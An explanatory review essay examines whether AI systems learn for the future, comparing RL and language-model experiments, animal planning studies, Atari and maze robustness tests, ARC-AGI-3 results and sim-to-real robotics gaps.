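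Without a clock, the agent failed because its policy depended only on the current cell. Such a policy cannot make the agent stay at A for three steps and then leave, because the input is the same at each of those steps. Between the patches, the input also doesn't show whether the agent is heading for A or B. Bai and colleagues describe the baselines' failure as expected, and they acknowledge that the environment is deterministic, periodic and simple. An agent with a memory could in principle have counted the steps, but according to the appendix, the standard algorithms in this comparison had no memory.

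The difference in speed is more interesting, since the modified FQI and SAC were also given the time. Some of it probably comes from ProForg's other advantages. ProForg's search has the rules of movement built in, whereas the other two must learn from experience where each action leads. The rewards on the track also don't depend on what the agent does (a patch fades at the same rate whether or not anyone is feeding there), so predicting them is a plain supervised learning problem, which ProForg is designed for. The type of regression model matters as well. ProForg normally uses decision trees, while SAC uses neural networks. With a neural network, ProForg was between four and ten times slower, depending on the passage of the paper.

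The published version adds a third competitor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adapted to run without resets. PPO updates its policy every 512 steps, so by the figures above ProForg would have converged before PPO's first update. ProForg is very efficient on this task, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that efficiency comes from looking ahead and how much from knowing how the track works.

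In the abstract of their preprint, Bai and colleagues wrote that modern RL algorithms "fail to learn" in non-stationary environments without resets. In the abstract published in June 2026, they wrote more cautiously that these algorithms, "which assume stationarity, struggle" there, and added that the gap in speed appeared on "a simple 1-D foraging benchmark". The later wording fits the results better, because even the unmodified algorithms settled on some policy, and with a clock they found the best one.

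Giving a learner the time is realistic, because most deployed systems have access to a clock and many of the changes they face, such as those between weekdays and weekends or summer and winter, follow a schedule. Adding the time would be an easy improvement for a system whose designers had left it out. The tasks are much less realistic in other ways. The change is regular and continues forever, its period is among those the encoding provides, and the learner trains on many complete cycles before the test.

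No experiment in these papers involves a deployed system, or an agent that trained in one environment and then had to act in another. The experiments are not evidence about whether AI systems that succeed on benchmarks fail in the real world. They support one step of the argument that missing tests of future-oriented learning explain such failures, because they are evidence that an agent without the means to anticipate a regular change can do much worse than an agent that has them. They don't show whether an agent trained in a video game lacks those means.

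### Two small language models

De Silva and colleagues also tested whether language models could learn prospectively from examples in a prompt. Their 2024 results are for Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, which were small models even then, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2026, whose forecasting ability would need to be tested separately.

Each prompt contained a sequence of 0s and 1s and an English sentence about the process that generated it. The process was a coin with fixed odds, two coins used alternately, or a two-state chain. Each model had to continue the sequence with the 20 most likely outcomes. The number of observations ranged from 1 to 100, and the error was averaged over 100 random sequences for each length. More observations did not reduce the error of either model, whereas a simple statistical learner improved steadily.

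According to a figure caption in the paper, this is a sign that language models "are incapable of prospection", but the text beside it says that the experiments do not settle the question. The strongest reason for caution is that the models also fell short on the coin with fixed odds, where there is no change to anticipate. In a separate check, the models had to produce ten tosses of a coin that gives 1 three-quarters of the time. Their probability of producing a 1 ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the tosses so far, and averaged about one half. A model that cannot imitate a biased coin may fail the harder tests for reasons unrelated to time.

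The form of the question may have added to the error. For a coin that gives 1 in one toss out of five, a realistic-looking continuation with a few scattered 1s is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 20% for twenty 0s in a row. The prompt for the two coins also included the information that outcomes in odd and even positions have different probabilities, so the models only had to estimate those probabilities and keep track of the position, not discover the pattern.

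The researchers kept the prompts plain and did not explain prospective risk because, they note, such models are sensitive to phrasing. Adding spaces between the digits made no real difference. They also tried some larger models informally. ChatGPT answered correctly for the coin with fixed odds, perhaps because it wrote out intermediate steps, but its error remained high on the other two processes. GPT-4o and Gemini did not give a complete answer for the two-state chain, though they correctly outlined the steps for finding one.

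## Tests of future-oriented ability in animals and in AI

The Future Learning Collective bases its claim about test environments partly on a comparison with animals. Its members believe that animals learn for the future, and that AI researchers could adapt the experiments that show this. The best-known experiments involve food and tools, and psychologists still disagree about whether the animals needed any foresight to produce these results.

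### Scrub-jays and the next day's breakfast

Scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later, which biologists call caching. In 2007 Raby, Clayton and colleagues tested whether the birds cache with the next morning in mind. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On six consecutive days, each jay had access to one of two compartments. Only one of the two offered food during the first two hours, after which the bird could eat freely. The food was powdered, so the jays couldn't hide any. On the sixth evening they received whole items and could cache in both compartments for the only time in the experiment.

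According to the review *Time in mind*, the eight birds hid about 16.3 items on average in the compartment without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food for breakfast. The jays preferred to stock each compartment with the food it had lacked.

Simple trial and error doesn't explain this, because these birds cached only once and had no earlier result to learn from, though it could explain several other jay experiments. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may simply tend to put each food where they have seen little of it, which would spread their stores and limit the loss to a thief. In the 2007 design, the compartment that had lacked breakfast was also the one that would lack it the next day, so a bird responding only to where food had been missing would choose the same compartment as a bird planning ahead.

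Amodio, Clayton and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A bird that started with peanuts in compartment A had the following schedule.

| | Compartment A | Compartment B | Compartment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on the three past visits | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts |
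| Food on the next visit, if the pattern continues | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| Hidden by a bird that evens out past supplies | Mostly macadamias | Mostly peanuts | Mostly macadamias |
| Hidden by a bird that provides for the next visit | Mostly peanuts | Mostly macadamias | Mostly peanuts |

In terms of learning theory, a bird that provides for its next visit has learned the cycle, rather than just tallying the food in each place without regard to time.

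The jays did neither. Six of the nine birds reached the test, and Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of what those six hid. Given the data, a model in which each bird had its own favourite food and ignored the compartment had a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.0014 for the best planning model and 0.00001 for the tally model. But the six birds hid only 62 items between them. One hid nothing, another hid one item, and a third hid 28 peanuts, spread almost evenly over the compartments. A second experiment, in which the birds met either food or an empty bowl, also supported neither explanation.

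This is weak evidence against planning in scrub-jays, because it comes from a different species and the first task may have been too hard. However, the review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that the 2007 result did not replicate in Canada jays either.

### Apes that keep a tool

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave bonobos and orangutans what psychologists call the spoon test. The name comes from an Estonian folktale about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed.

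The apes first learned to get grapes out of a container by inserting a plastic pipe. In the test, a transparent panel blocked the container, and the ape could choose from four objects, including the pipe. It then went to another room, and the researchers cleared away any objects it left behind. When the ape returned an hour later, the panel was gone. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that three bonobos and three orangutans each took the test 16 times and succeeded 7 times on average, with individual scores from 2 to 15. An ape choosing at random would pick the pipe a quarter of the time, and would still have to carry it out and back to succeed. The best bonobo and the best orangutan later succeeded in about half of their trials with a 14-hour overnight delay.

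The psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected that the pipe was the only object the apes had experience using. They might have taken it because they associated it with grapes, without thinking about the next hour. He also pointed out that most of them did not bring it back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as he would expect if they were gradually learning an association.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this kind of explanation by simulation. His simulated animal stores two numbers for each situation S: v, the value of taking a particular action there, and w, the value of the situation itself. When the action leads to a new situation S′, it updates both:

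Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)  Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of S′ (high for food, zero for a pipe), w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2. The higher the v of an action, the more likely the animal is to choose it.

Suppose the grapes are worth 6, all the w values start at zero and actions cost nothing. After the first success, the container's value rises to 1.2. After the second, the container is worth 2.16 and the pipe 0.24, because the pipe led to a container that already had some value. After the third, the pipe is worth 0.62. With practice, the pipe gains value from the grapes it leads to, so the animal comes to want the pipe for its own sake. The hour's delay has little effect, since both kinds of value are long-term memories.

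Simulated animals with this rule chose the useful tool more often than chance, and improved during the first two ape experiments much as the real apes did. When Lind removed w and left only the first equation, the simulated animals failed. He concludes that associative learning could account for the whole result, though the match doesn't prove that apes learn this way.

Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out simple reinforcement with a control test in which an ape that brought back the right tool received a reward without having to use it. The apes rarely brought it, which suggests that in the other tests they were not just repeating a rewarded habit of carrying the tool. Lind's simulation fits this test worst. He argues that the result is hard to interpret because the link between tool and reward was less clear, and two of the four apes never attempted the task.

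### The dispute over ravens

Critics of the jay studies could say that caching is a specialised instinct, so in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) used tasks for which ravens have no obvious instinct. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a bottle cap for food. Later they chose from a tray that held three useless objects and either the stone or the cap, which they could use only after a 15-minute wait.

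Five ravens took part, four in each task. They picked the stone in 50 of 56 choices and the cap in 143 of 144. With a 17-hour delay, they chose correctly and later used the object in about 89% of the stone trials and 96% of the cap trials. When the tray also held a small piece of food, they still took the stone or the cap about 73% of the time, to get better food later.

Kabadayi and Osvath give two main reasons why habit can't explain this. First, all the ravens chose correctly on their first trial in each task, before anyone had rewarded them for saving anything. Second, when they could use the object immediately instead of after 15 minutes, they chose it over the small piece of food every time. If they valued the object only for itself, the delay should have made no difference.

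Lind's model reproduces both patterns. The ravens had already exchanged the cap for rewards many times (in 35 training trials) and had some experience of getting nothing for the useless objects, so the cap was valuable before the first choice. The test with no delay came last, after many more rewards, and each correct choice in it could earn food straight away. The simulation also reproduces the difference between species, because the ravens had more training than the apes, but it underestimates how well the ravens did with the stone.

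Osvath himself had allowed for such an explanation in an earlier study of apes, *Great apes can defer exchange*. The apes might have picked the exchange item simply because researchers had rewarded them for it so often during training.

Researchers from both sides of the argument then worked together on a stricter test. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, trained crows to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own device. In the test, a crow saw one device with food in it, waited five minutes in another compartment, chose among five objects, and could return to the device ten minutes later. The right choice alternated between the stone and the hook. The stick had earned the crow the most food in recent training, so a crow that picked the most valuable tool would fail.

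Nine crows started training and four reached the test. In ten trials each, three of them chose correctly 9, 7 and 7 times and the fourth 3 times, where chance was 2. This is good evidence against Povinelli's simplest version of the association theory. It doesn't rule out a more elaborate version, because the crows had already learned which tool went with which device. A crow that remembered seeing the stone device could take the stone without imagining the device's return. Boeckle and colleagues suggest controlling for this by removing or destroying the device in front of the crow and seeing whether it still takes the tool.

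The dispute also affects the comparison with AI. Lind's rule closely resembles the reinforcement learning used to train game-playing agents. If it explains what the apes and ravens did, then an ordinary RL agent could pass the same tests, so they can't reveal an ability that animals have and AI lacks. In its survey of animal planning, the Future Learning Collective treats the matter as largely settled and does not discuss this problem. The most useful designs for AI researchers to copy are probably those used with the Eurasian jays and the crows, because in those tests the choice favored by past rewards differs from the one that meets future needs.

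### What common AI benchmarks demand

Most AI benchmarks do not have this structure. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the famous results in Atari, Go and StarCraft came from optimising an agent over millions or billions of steps in a fixed environment. Later benchmarks varied the starting conditions or the look of the levels but usually kept the rules and objectives. Ying and colleagues propose a new kind of benchmark, so they have reason to stress the faults of existing ones, but the designs of several well-known environments support their criticism.

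Atari is a collection of old console games, and Procgen is a set of 16 simpler games that generate new levels automatically. NetHack is a long dungeon game that creates a new dungeon each time and ends when the player's character dies. Animal-AI, which came out in 2019, is a simulated arena with tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as finding food that has gone out of sight. In SWE-bench, a system has to fix real bugs in open-source software. In Vending-Bench, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes ForageWorld, a grid world in which an agent has to find food and water and avoid predators.

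| Environment | Are there resets? | Do the rules change? | Is the reward known in advance? | Does information pay off only in a later task? | Is learning during the test scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Yes | No | Yes, points | No | Not usually |
| Procgen | Yes | No, only the levels | Yes, points | No | No |
| NetHack | Yes, after death | No, only the dungeon | Yes, usually points | No, only later in the same game | No |
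| Animal-AI | Yes | No, only the layout | Yes, food | No | No |
| SWE-bench | Yes, for each bug | No | Partly; hidden tests decide | No | No |
| Vending-Bench | Not during a run | No, but demand varies | Yes, money | No, only later in the same run | Only through the final balance |
| ForageWorld | Yes, after death | No, but food runs out and returns | Yes, survival | No, only later in the same life | Only through survival |

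Some of these environments require considerable foresight. A NetHack player who finds out what a potion does can use that knowledge hundreds of moves later, but not in the next game, because the game shuffles the potions' appearances between attempts. Demand in Vending-Bench depends on factors such as the day of the week and the season. A model could learn the weekly pattern during a run, as in the theorists' examples of repeating processes, but not the yearly one, because a run lasts some months and includes each season at most once. If the model stocks up for the summer, it is relying on general knowledge from its training.

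ForageWorld also shows that a standard agent can learn to look ahead when the environment rewards doing so. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a network with a memory by ordinary RL, with an extra objective of tracking its own position. They could use the network's internal activity to predict where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later, although nothing in the training explicitly required planning.

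Of the seven, Animal-AI is the closest to the Collective's proposal for comparing machines with animals, and it predates the white paper by more than two years. Its tasks cover several of the abilities animal psychologists study. But an agent faces each task separately, so it gains nothing by learning something in one task for use in the next.

### Predicting the future is not the same as learning for it

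Current AI systems can be good at forecasting. One has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament in which competitors, including experienced human forecasters, give probabilities for real events. This is a demanding test of prediction in a changing world. Competitors make their forecasts before the outcomes are known, so a system can't have memorised the answers from its training data.

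Winning such a tournament does not require prospective learning, however. A language model whose parameters never change could do well by reading the latest news and reasoning about each question separately. The score measures the accuracy of its forecasts, not whether it learned from questions that had already closed. To test for such learning, researchers could enter two copies of the same system, let only one keep its record of past forecasts and outcomes, and see whether that copy's lead grew over the season.

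In psychology, prospective memory means remembering to do something intended for later, such as posting a letter on the way home. A test of this for a language model would give it an instruction early in a long job and check whether it acts at the right moment without a reminder. If the instruction is still in the text the model can read, this mainly tests whether it detects the cue. The test is harder for an agent that runs out of space for text and has to summarise its own notes, because it must choose what to keep before it is clear what it will need. That is much closer to what the Collective means by learning for the future.

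Learning across a sequence of tasks is the most direct test of the three. The Collective proposes measuring how much information a learner transfers from one task to another, instead of how well it eventually performs. For a task that comes late in a sequence, this could be

transfer = score after the earlier tasks − score of a fresh copy on the same task.

If the learner then returns to an early task, a second comparison shows whether the later tasks helped it or made it forget. Researchers could run such a test on existing software benchmarks by having an agent fix one project's bugs in the order users reported them. A capable model might fix most of the bugs without any experience of the earlier ones, in which case its score for the whole sequence would be high but the transfer would be near zero. Transfer could also be low because the tasks had little in common, so the designers would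 have to make sure that the early tasks contained something useful for the later ones.

### Whether the premise was true in 2022, and whether it still is

The Collective's complaint about "most" artificial test environments was fair for the benchmarks that researchers relied on in 2022, which reset the environment, kept the rules fixed and scored the finished policy. Exceptions include work from 2018 in which the goals changed between tasks and work from 2021 in which an agent had to infer hidden rules, both cited by Ying and colleagues.

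By 2026 the claim needs more qualification, because some tests of AI systems do reward looking ahead or adapting quickly. These include long business simulations, forecasting tournaments about events that have not happened yet, and games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The narrower claim, that artificial environments don't require agents to learn now for a different task later, is better supported. None of the seven environments in the table requires this, and an agent could get a top score in any of them without carrying anything it learned into the next task.

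## Experiments with altered and unseen games

Researchers can test what an agent has learned from a game by changing one feature and letting the agent play on without retraining. If the score collapses, the agent was relying on something that the change took away. Researchers have also tested agents on games the agents had never trained on. Both kinds of experiment are limited to games, but they show how narrow the skill behind a high score can be.

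### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games. They designed most of the variations to be easier than the original game, or at least no harder. A lower score on a harder game would prove little, because people would probably do worse too. The games' source code is not public, so they overwrote values in the console's memory during play. In their version of Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent.

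The six main agents were DQN, three later variants of it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an RL design that spreads training across many machines. Each learned from the screen image over 200 million frames of the original game, or more than 38 days of continuous play.

For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people online and used data from 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The table shows how the people and three of the agents scored in the original and altered games.

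| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player appears as a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Asterix | Obelix replaces Asterix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist | Two police cars chase the player; robberies pay more | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling | "Top pins" variant | 34 → 41 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 |
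| Boxing | Player is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes are aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
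| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| River Raid | Player can fire only at unavoidable obstacles | 14,030 → 757 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
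| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

Many of these failures are catastrophic in the sense of a fall to near or below chance. The researchers also measured the score of random play in each version. By their figures, PPO lost at least 97% of its lead over random play in nine of the 15 games: Bank Heist, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, River Raid and Seaquest. IMPALA, which held up best of the six, failed as badly in five. (Raw scores can mislead, because some versions pay more. Random play earns about 2,060 points in the altered Asterix and 220 in the original, so PPO's drop there is worse than it looks. In Bowling, PPO's score rose from 67 to 80, but random play went from 63 to 90.)

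People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They got slightly worse at Bank Heist and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man. However, they could keep learning during the 15 minutes of the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. They also always played the altered game last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. And their original scores were lower, so they had less room to fall. In Pong, people went from losing by 15 points to losing by 12, while DQN went from winning by 19 to losing by 15, so the two were about equally bad at the altered version. On average, only eight or nine people played each game, and in Frostbite the 95% confidence interval for their mean score runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

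The choice of variations also increased the contrast between agents and people, because Blüml and colleagues picked 15 on which most agents did badly and they expected people to do well. PPO's raw score rose in six of the full set of 32 variations.

### Changes to the picture and changes to the game

Some alterations changed only how the game looked. New colours in River Raid cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, far below the 1,476 points that random play earned. PPO played Breakout very badly when the paddle and ball were red, but no worse than usual when the blocks were red.

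One possible remedy is to give the agent the objects on the screen instead of the raw image, either as a list of positions and types or as a picture with the background masked out. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO, and colour changes hardly affected them. In River Raid, the agent given the masked picture scored 7,948 before the colour change and 7,638 after. These agents still failed under most changes to the gameplay, and the one given the masked picture scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies, as ordinary PPO did. The most robust agent, SCoBots, chooses its actions with decision trees, and its performance fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

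The Pong result has a known explanation. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so its height indicates the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents use the opponent's position to return the ball, an instance of shortcut learning. When the opponent stands still, agents lose this cue, although the ball is still visible. Maps of the parts of the image that influence the agent did not expose the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

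In other games, the change removes the points that the agent had learned to collect. In Kangaroo, a player scores by punching monkeys, picking fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. The researchers note that agents prioritized fighting enemies over rescuing the baby, so without monkeys they had little left to do. A person sees at once that the way to the baby is clear. It is debatable whether the agents failed at an easier version of the same task, since they were trained to score points, not to rescue the baby as such.

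It is also hard to predict which agent will fail. When the cars in Freeway stood still, PPO's score fell from 31 to 8 and IMPALA's rose slightly. In a second variant, where the cars stopped at the edge, PPO's score rose to 39 and IMPALA's fell to 11. Testing either agent on only one of these variants would have misrepresented how it handles stationary cars.

Blüml and colleagues concede that results from Atari's stylised graphics may not carry over to more realistic settings. They also warn that developers could fit their agents to these particular variations, which would spoil the test.

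### Earlier tests with new backgrounds and new levels

*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) had already raised doubts about game scores. It replaced the black backgrounds of 16 Atari games with videos of cars driving. The agents failed completely in some games and scored only slightly lower in others. This tested learning amid clutter rather than adaptation to a sudden change, because the agents trained with the videos in place and the test drew on the same 840 clips. More surprisingly, when Zhang and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make simple bodies run or swim, two algorithms still learned policies as good as before. An agent could therefore reach a normal score on those tasks without reacting to anything it saw.

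CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020), both from Karl Cobbe and colleagues, let researchers train an agent on some of the generated levels and test it on others. If the agent does much better on the levels it trained on, it has partly memorised them. This is a milder test than an altered game because the new levels keep the old rules. Blüml and colleagues point out that varied levels did not stop some agents from learning to pursue the wrong goal.

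### Language models in games they have not seen

An agent built on a language model might cope better with unfamiliar games than one trained only on Pong, because it already has general knowledge of keys, doors and enemies. In 2016, Togelius described a competition that scored programs on games the programs' designers had not seen, and he and other researchers have since adapted its software for language models. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game-description language to produce new games and levels quickly, which gives models less chance to fit the test. After updating an older game benchmark for language models, Togelius said, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them," in an NYU Tandon interview titled *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

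*AI Gamestore* (2026) found that the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of its games. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world works.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, which researchers can switch on and off to test each ability. But its six games are popular, so they may already be in a model's training data.

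### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI reasoning tests. The games come without instructions, rules or a stated goal, and human testers can solve all of them. When the Foundation released the collection in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6 (according to the April revision of the Foundation's paper). The Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

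In March, these results supported the claim that AI agents cannot handle novel environments. By September, within six months of the release, at least one system could work out the rules and goals of many unfamiliar games by playing them, so the claim was too broad.

The 62.7% comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every provider. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which controls what stays in the text the model can read during a game. The Foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models. The higher figure is also relevant because it shows what a well-engineered system can do, and people deploy a model together with its software. The 37-point gap suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in retaining what the model had already found out, though the harnesses may differ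 in other ways as well.

It is less clear how novel the games were. Each game was new to the model, but from March onwards developers knew what sort of puzzle to expect, and the scores do not show how much they trained for it. A high score on a different kind of game, with no time to prepare, would be stronger evidence of general adaptability. The games are also turn-based, so slow decisions carry no penalty, and mistakes harm nobody.

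### Mazes that separate the causes of failure

A total score doesn't show why a system failed. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are handmade, so two of them may differ in many ways at once. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) instead built mazes from explicit parameters, such as grid size and the number of doors, switches and decoys, so they can change one and leave the rest of the maze as it was.

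The agent in this study is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It sees the maze from above and can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, toggle something, or declare that it is done. It is given the list of actions and the goal, but is not told what any object does. A key opens the door of the same colour. A switch, drawn as a circle on a tile, opens a gate elsewhere when the agent stands on it and toggles it.

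Most attempts fail, so the researchers also measure partial progress. A search program works out d, the smallest number of actions still needed to reach the goal, and progress is

p = 1 − d(end)/d(start).

An agent that starts 40 actions from the goal and stops when it is 30 away has made progress of 0.25. The distance d includes the actions needed to open doors and gates, so picking up the right key counts as progress, but standing next to the goal on the wrong side of a locked door counts for little.

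Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each tried 50 mazes, and together they succeeded in six of the 150 attempts. They failed in all 66 attempts that needed 61 or more actions, and in all 105 attempts at mazes with a switch and gate. In 38 of those 105, the agent stood at some point on a working switch, where a single toggle would have opened the gate. Only two of the 132 toggles in the experiment flipped a switch, while 15 opened a door. Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models could use familiar objects but didn't discover by experiment what an unfamiliar one does.

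Their preliminary tests cast some doubt on this explanation. On 15 other mazes, the same models were given a text description of the current state beside the picture, and they solved 27 out of 45. They solved only five when the researchers removed the text, and 25 when the researchers kept it and also explained how every mechanism works. In those tests, the models' main problem was reading the picture, and knowing the rules did not help. The researchers used pictures alone in the main experiment to test whether models could infer the effect of an action by comparing images, but a model that can't see that it is standing on a switch has no reason to toggle it.

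Guruprasad and colleagues accept that perception may explain part of the result. They also note that they tested only one unfamiliar mechanism and have no human scores on the same mazes. Claude Opus 4.8 is older than Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, so newer models may do better.

In the last 30 actions before a failure, Claude drove forward into a wall 91% of the time. It also reasoned less after a move that changed nothing (a median of 234 tokens, or word pieces) than after one that made progress (579). Kimi kept returning to places it had already visited, and Qwen used more and more of its actions to turn. The models failed to learn from what had just happened, which is a more basic problem than failing to learn for a later task.

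### The case that general game playing is unsolved

Togelius and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that no AI system is close to playing games in general. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they propose testing whether a system can win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store without earlier training on that game, in about the playing time a person needs. They call this a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

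They give different reasons for the two main types of agent. RL agents need too much practice. According to Popular Science, a curiosity-driven agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, whereas people usually learn even entirely new mechanics in under 10 hours. Language models learn mostly from text and not from sequences of game states and actions. These models also lack a way to build up and refine knowledge over long play, according to NYU Tandon's summary of the argument, *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*. This last point is close to the Future Learning Collective's complaint, since knowledge built up during play is useful only later.

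The paper predates the ARC-AGI-3 scores of July and September, and its statement that a language model will meet "almost certain failure" in an unseen game is now too strong for short turn-based puzzles. The proposed test is much harder, because commercial games can take tens of hours to learn, and many run in real time and have no single goal. There is some evidence of progress here too, as Popular Science mentions SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent from 2025 that can play some 3D games it did not specifically train on.

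NYU Tandon also concludes that an AI that cannot handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of real life. But the paper contains a partial counterexample. Togelius and colleagues regard programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that language models have in effect mastered because they trained on so much of it. A system can therefore fail at an unfamiliar game and still do useful work in a field that its training covered well. Researchers have to measure its performance in that field directly.

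### From one game to another

All of these experiments move agents between games rather than from a game to the real world. An agent that cannot play Breakout with a red ball would be a poor choice for controlling a robot by camera, because lighting changes throughout the day. But each agent in the Atari experiment trained on a single game with fixed graphics, and designers of real robots can train theirs on more varied images. The results are strong evidence that an agent can score highly using a skill that fails under small changes, but weak evidence about how often deployed systems have this weakness.

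These experiments are even weaker evidence that missing tests of future-oriented learning explain real-world failures. Each Atari alteration happens once, after training, and nothing in the original game hints at it, so a lack of foresight cannot explain why some agents failed and others coped. Reliance on one cue or one source of points is enough to explain the failures in Pong and Kangaroo. The mazes do require some learning for later use, because an agent that learns what a switch does can use that knowledge later in the same maze, but nothing it learns in one maze helps in the next.

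Researchers could change both experiments to test whether agents prepare for the future. In Pong, the opponent could stand still in every tenth match throughout training. Researchers could then test whether an agent with a memory changes its play before losing any points in that match. In the mazes, an agent could keep notes from one maze to the next, and the first maze could contain a switch that it does not need. An agent that tried the switch anyway should do better in the later mazes than a fresh copy without notes.

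## Trials that move robots and vehicles from simulation to the physical world

Robotics researchers can test the claim about real-world failure more directly than games researchers can. They train a policy in a simulator, load it onto a physical machine, and count how often it succeeds in each. The drop in success rate from simulator to machine is called the sim-to-real gap. In trials from 2025 and 2026, the gap ranges from zero to 75 percentage points, and some policies do better on the robot than in simulation.

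### What simulators get wrong

A simulator repeatedly calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later, using numbers for mass, shape, friction and motor strength. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists several common simulator errors. Simulators often supply the exact position of an object, which a real robot has to estimate from its sensors. Real gears have slack between their teeth, and real motors stick before they move and respond late. Most simulators also treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, so they model soft or flexible materials poorly.

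According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), careful measurement can often correct errors in a robot's geometry, such as its joint limits. Errors in forces are harder to remove because friction, slack, delay and deformation act together, and many simulators also simplify contact to run faster. A driving simulator must also model how other people react to what the car does.

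A simulator's scoring can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. In such a case, the robot scores lower in physical trials because the simulated score was too high, not because the robot became worse at the task.

A program that mislabels one photograph starts afresh with the next. A robot's mistake changes what it meets next, and as *Physical AI* notes, this loop amplifies any gap. A simple model shows how much depends on the policy. Suppose an error in the simulator pushes the robot off course by a distance d at every step, and the robot's own response multiplies the deviation it already has by g. The deviation x then follows

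xₜ₊₁ = g xₜ + d.

If d is 0.1 mm, the deviation after 50 steps is 0.5 mm for g = 0.8, 5 mm for g = 1, and about 116 mm for g = 1.1. A robot inserting a peg with 2 mm of clearance would succeed only in the first case, although the simulator's error is the same in all three. A policy that corrects its own deviations can therefore succeed despite simulator error that would make another policy fail.

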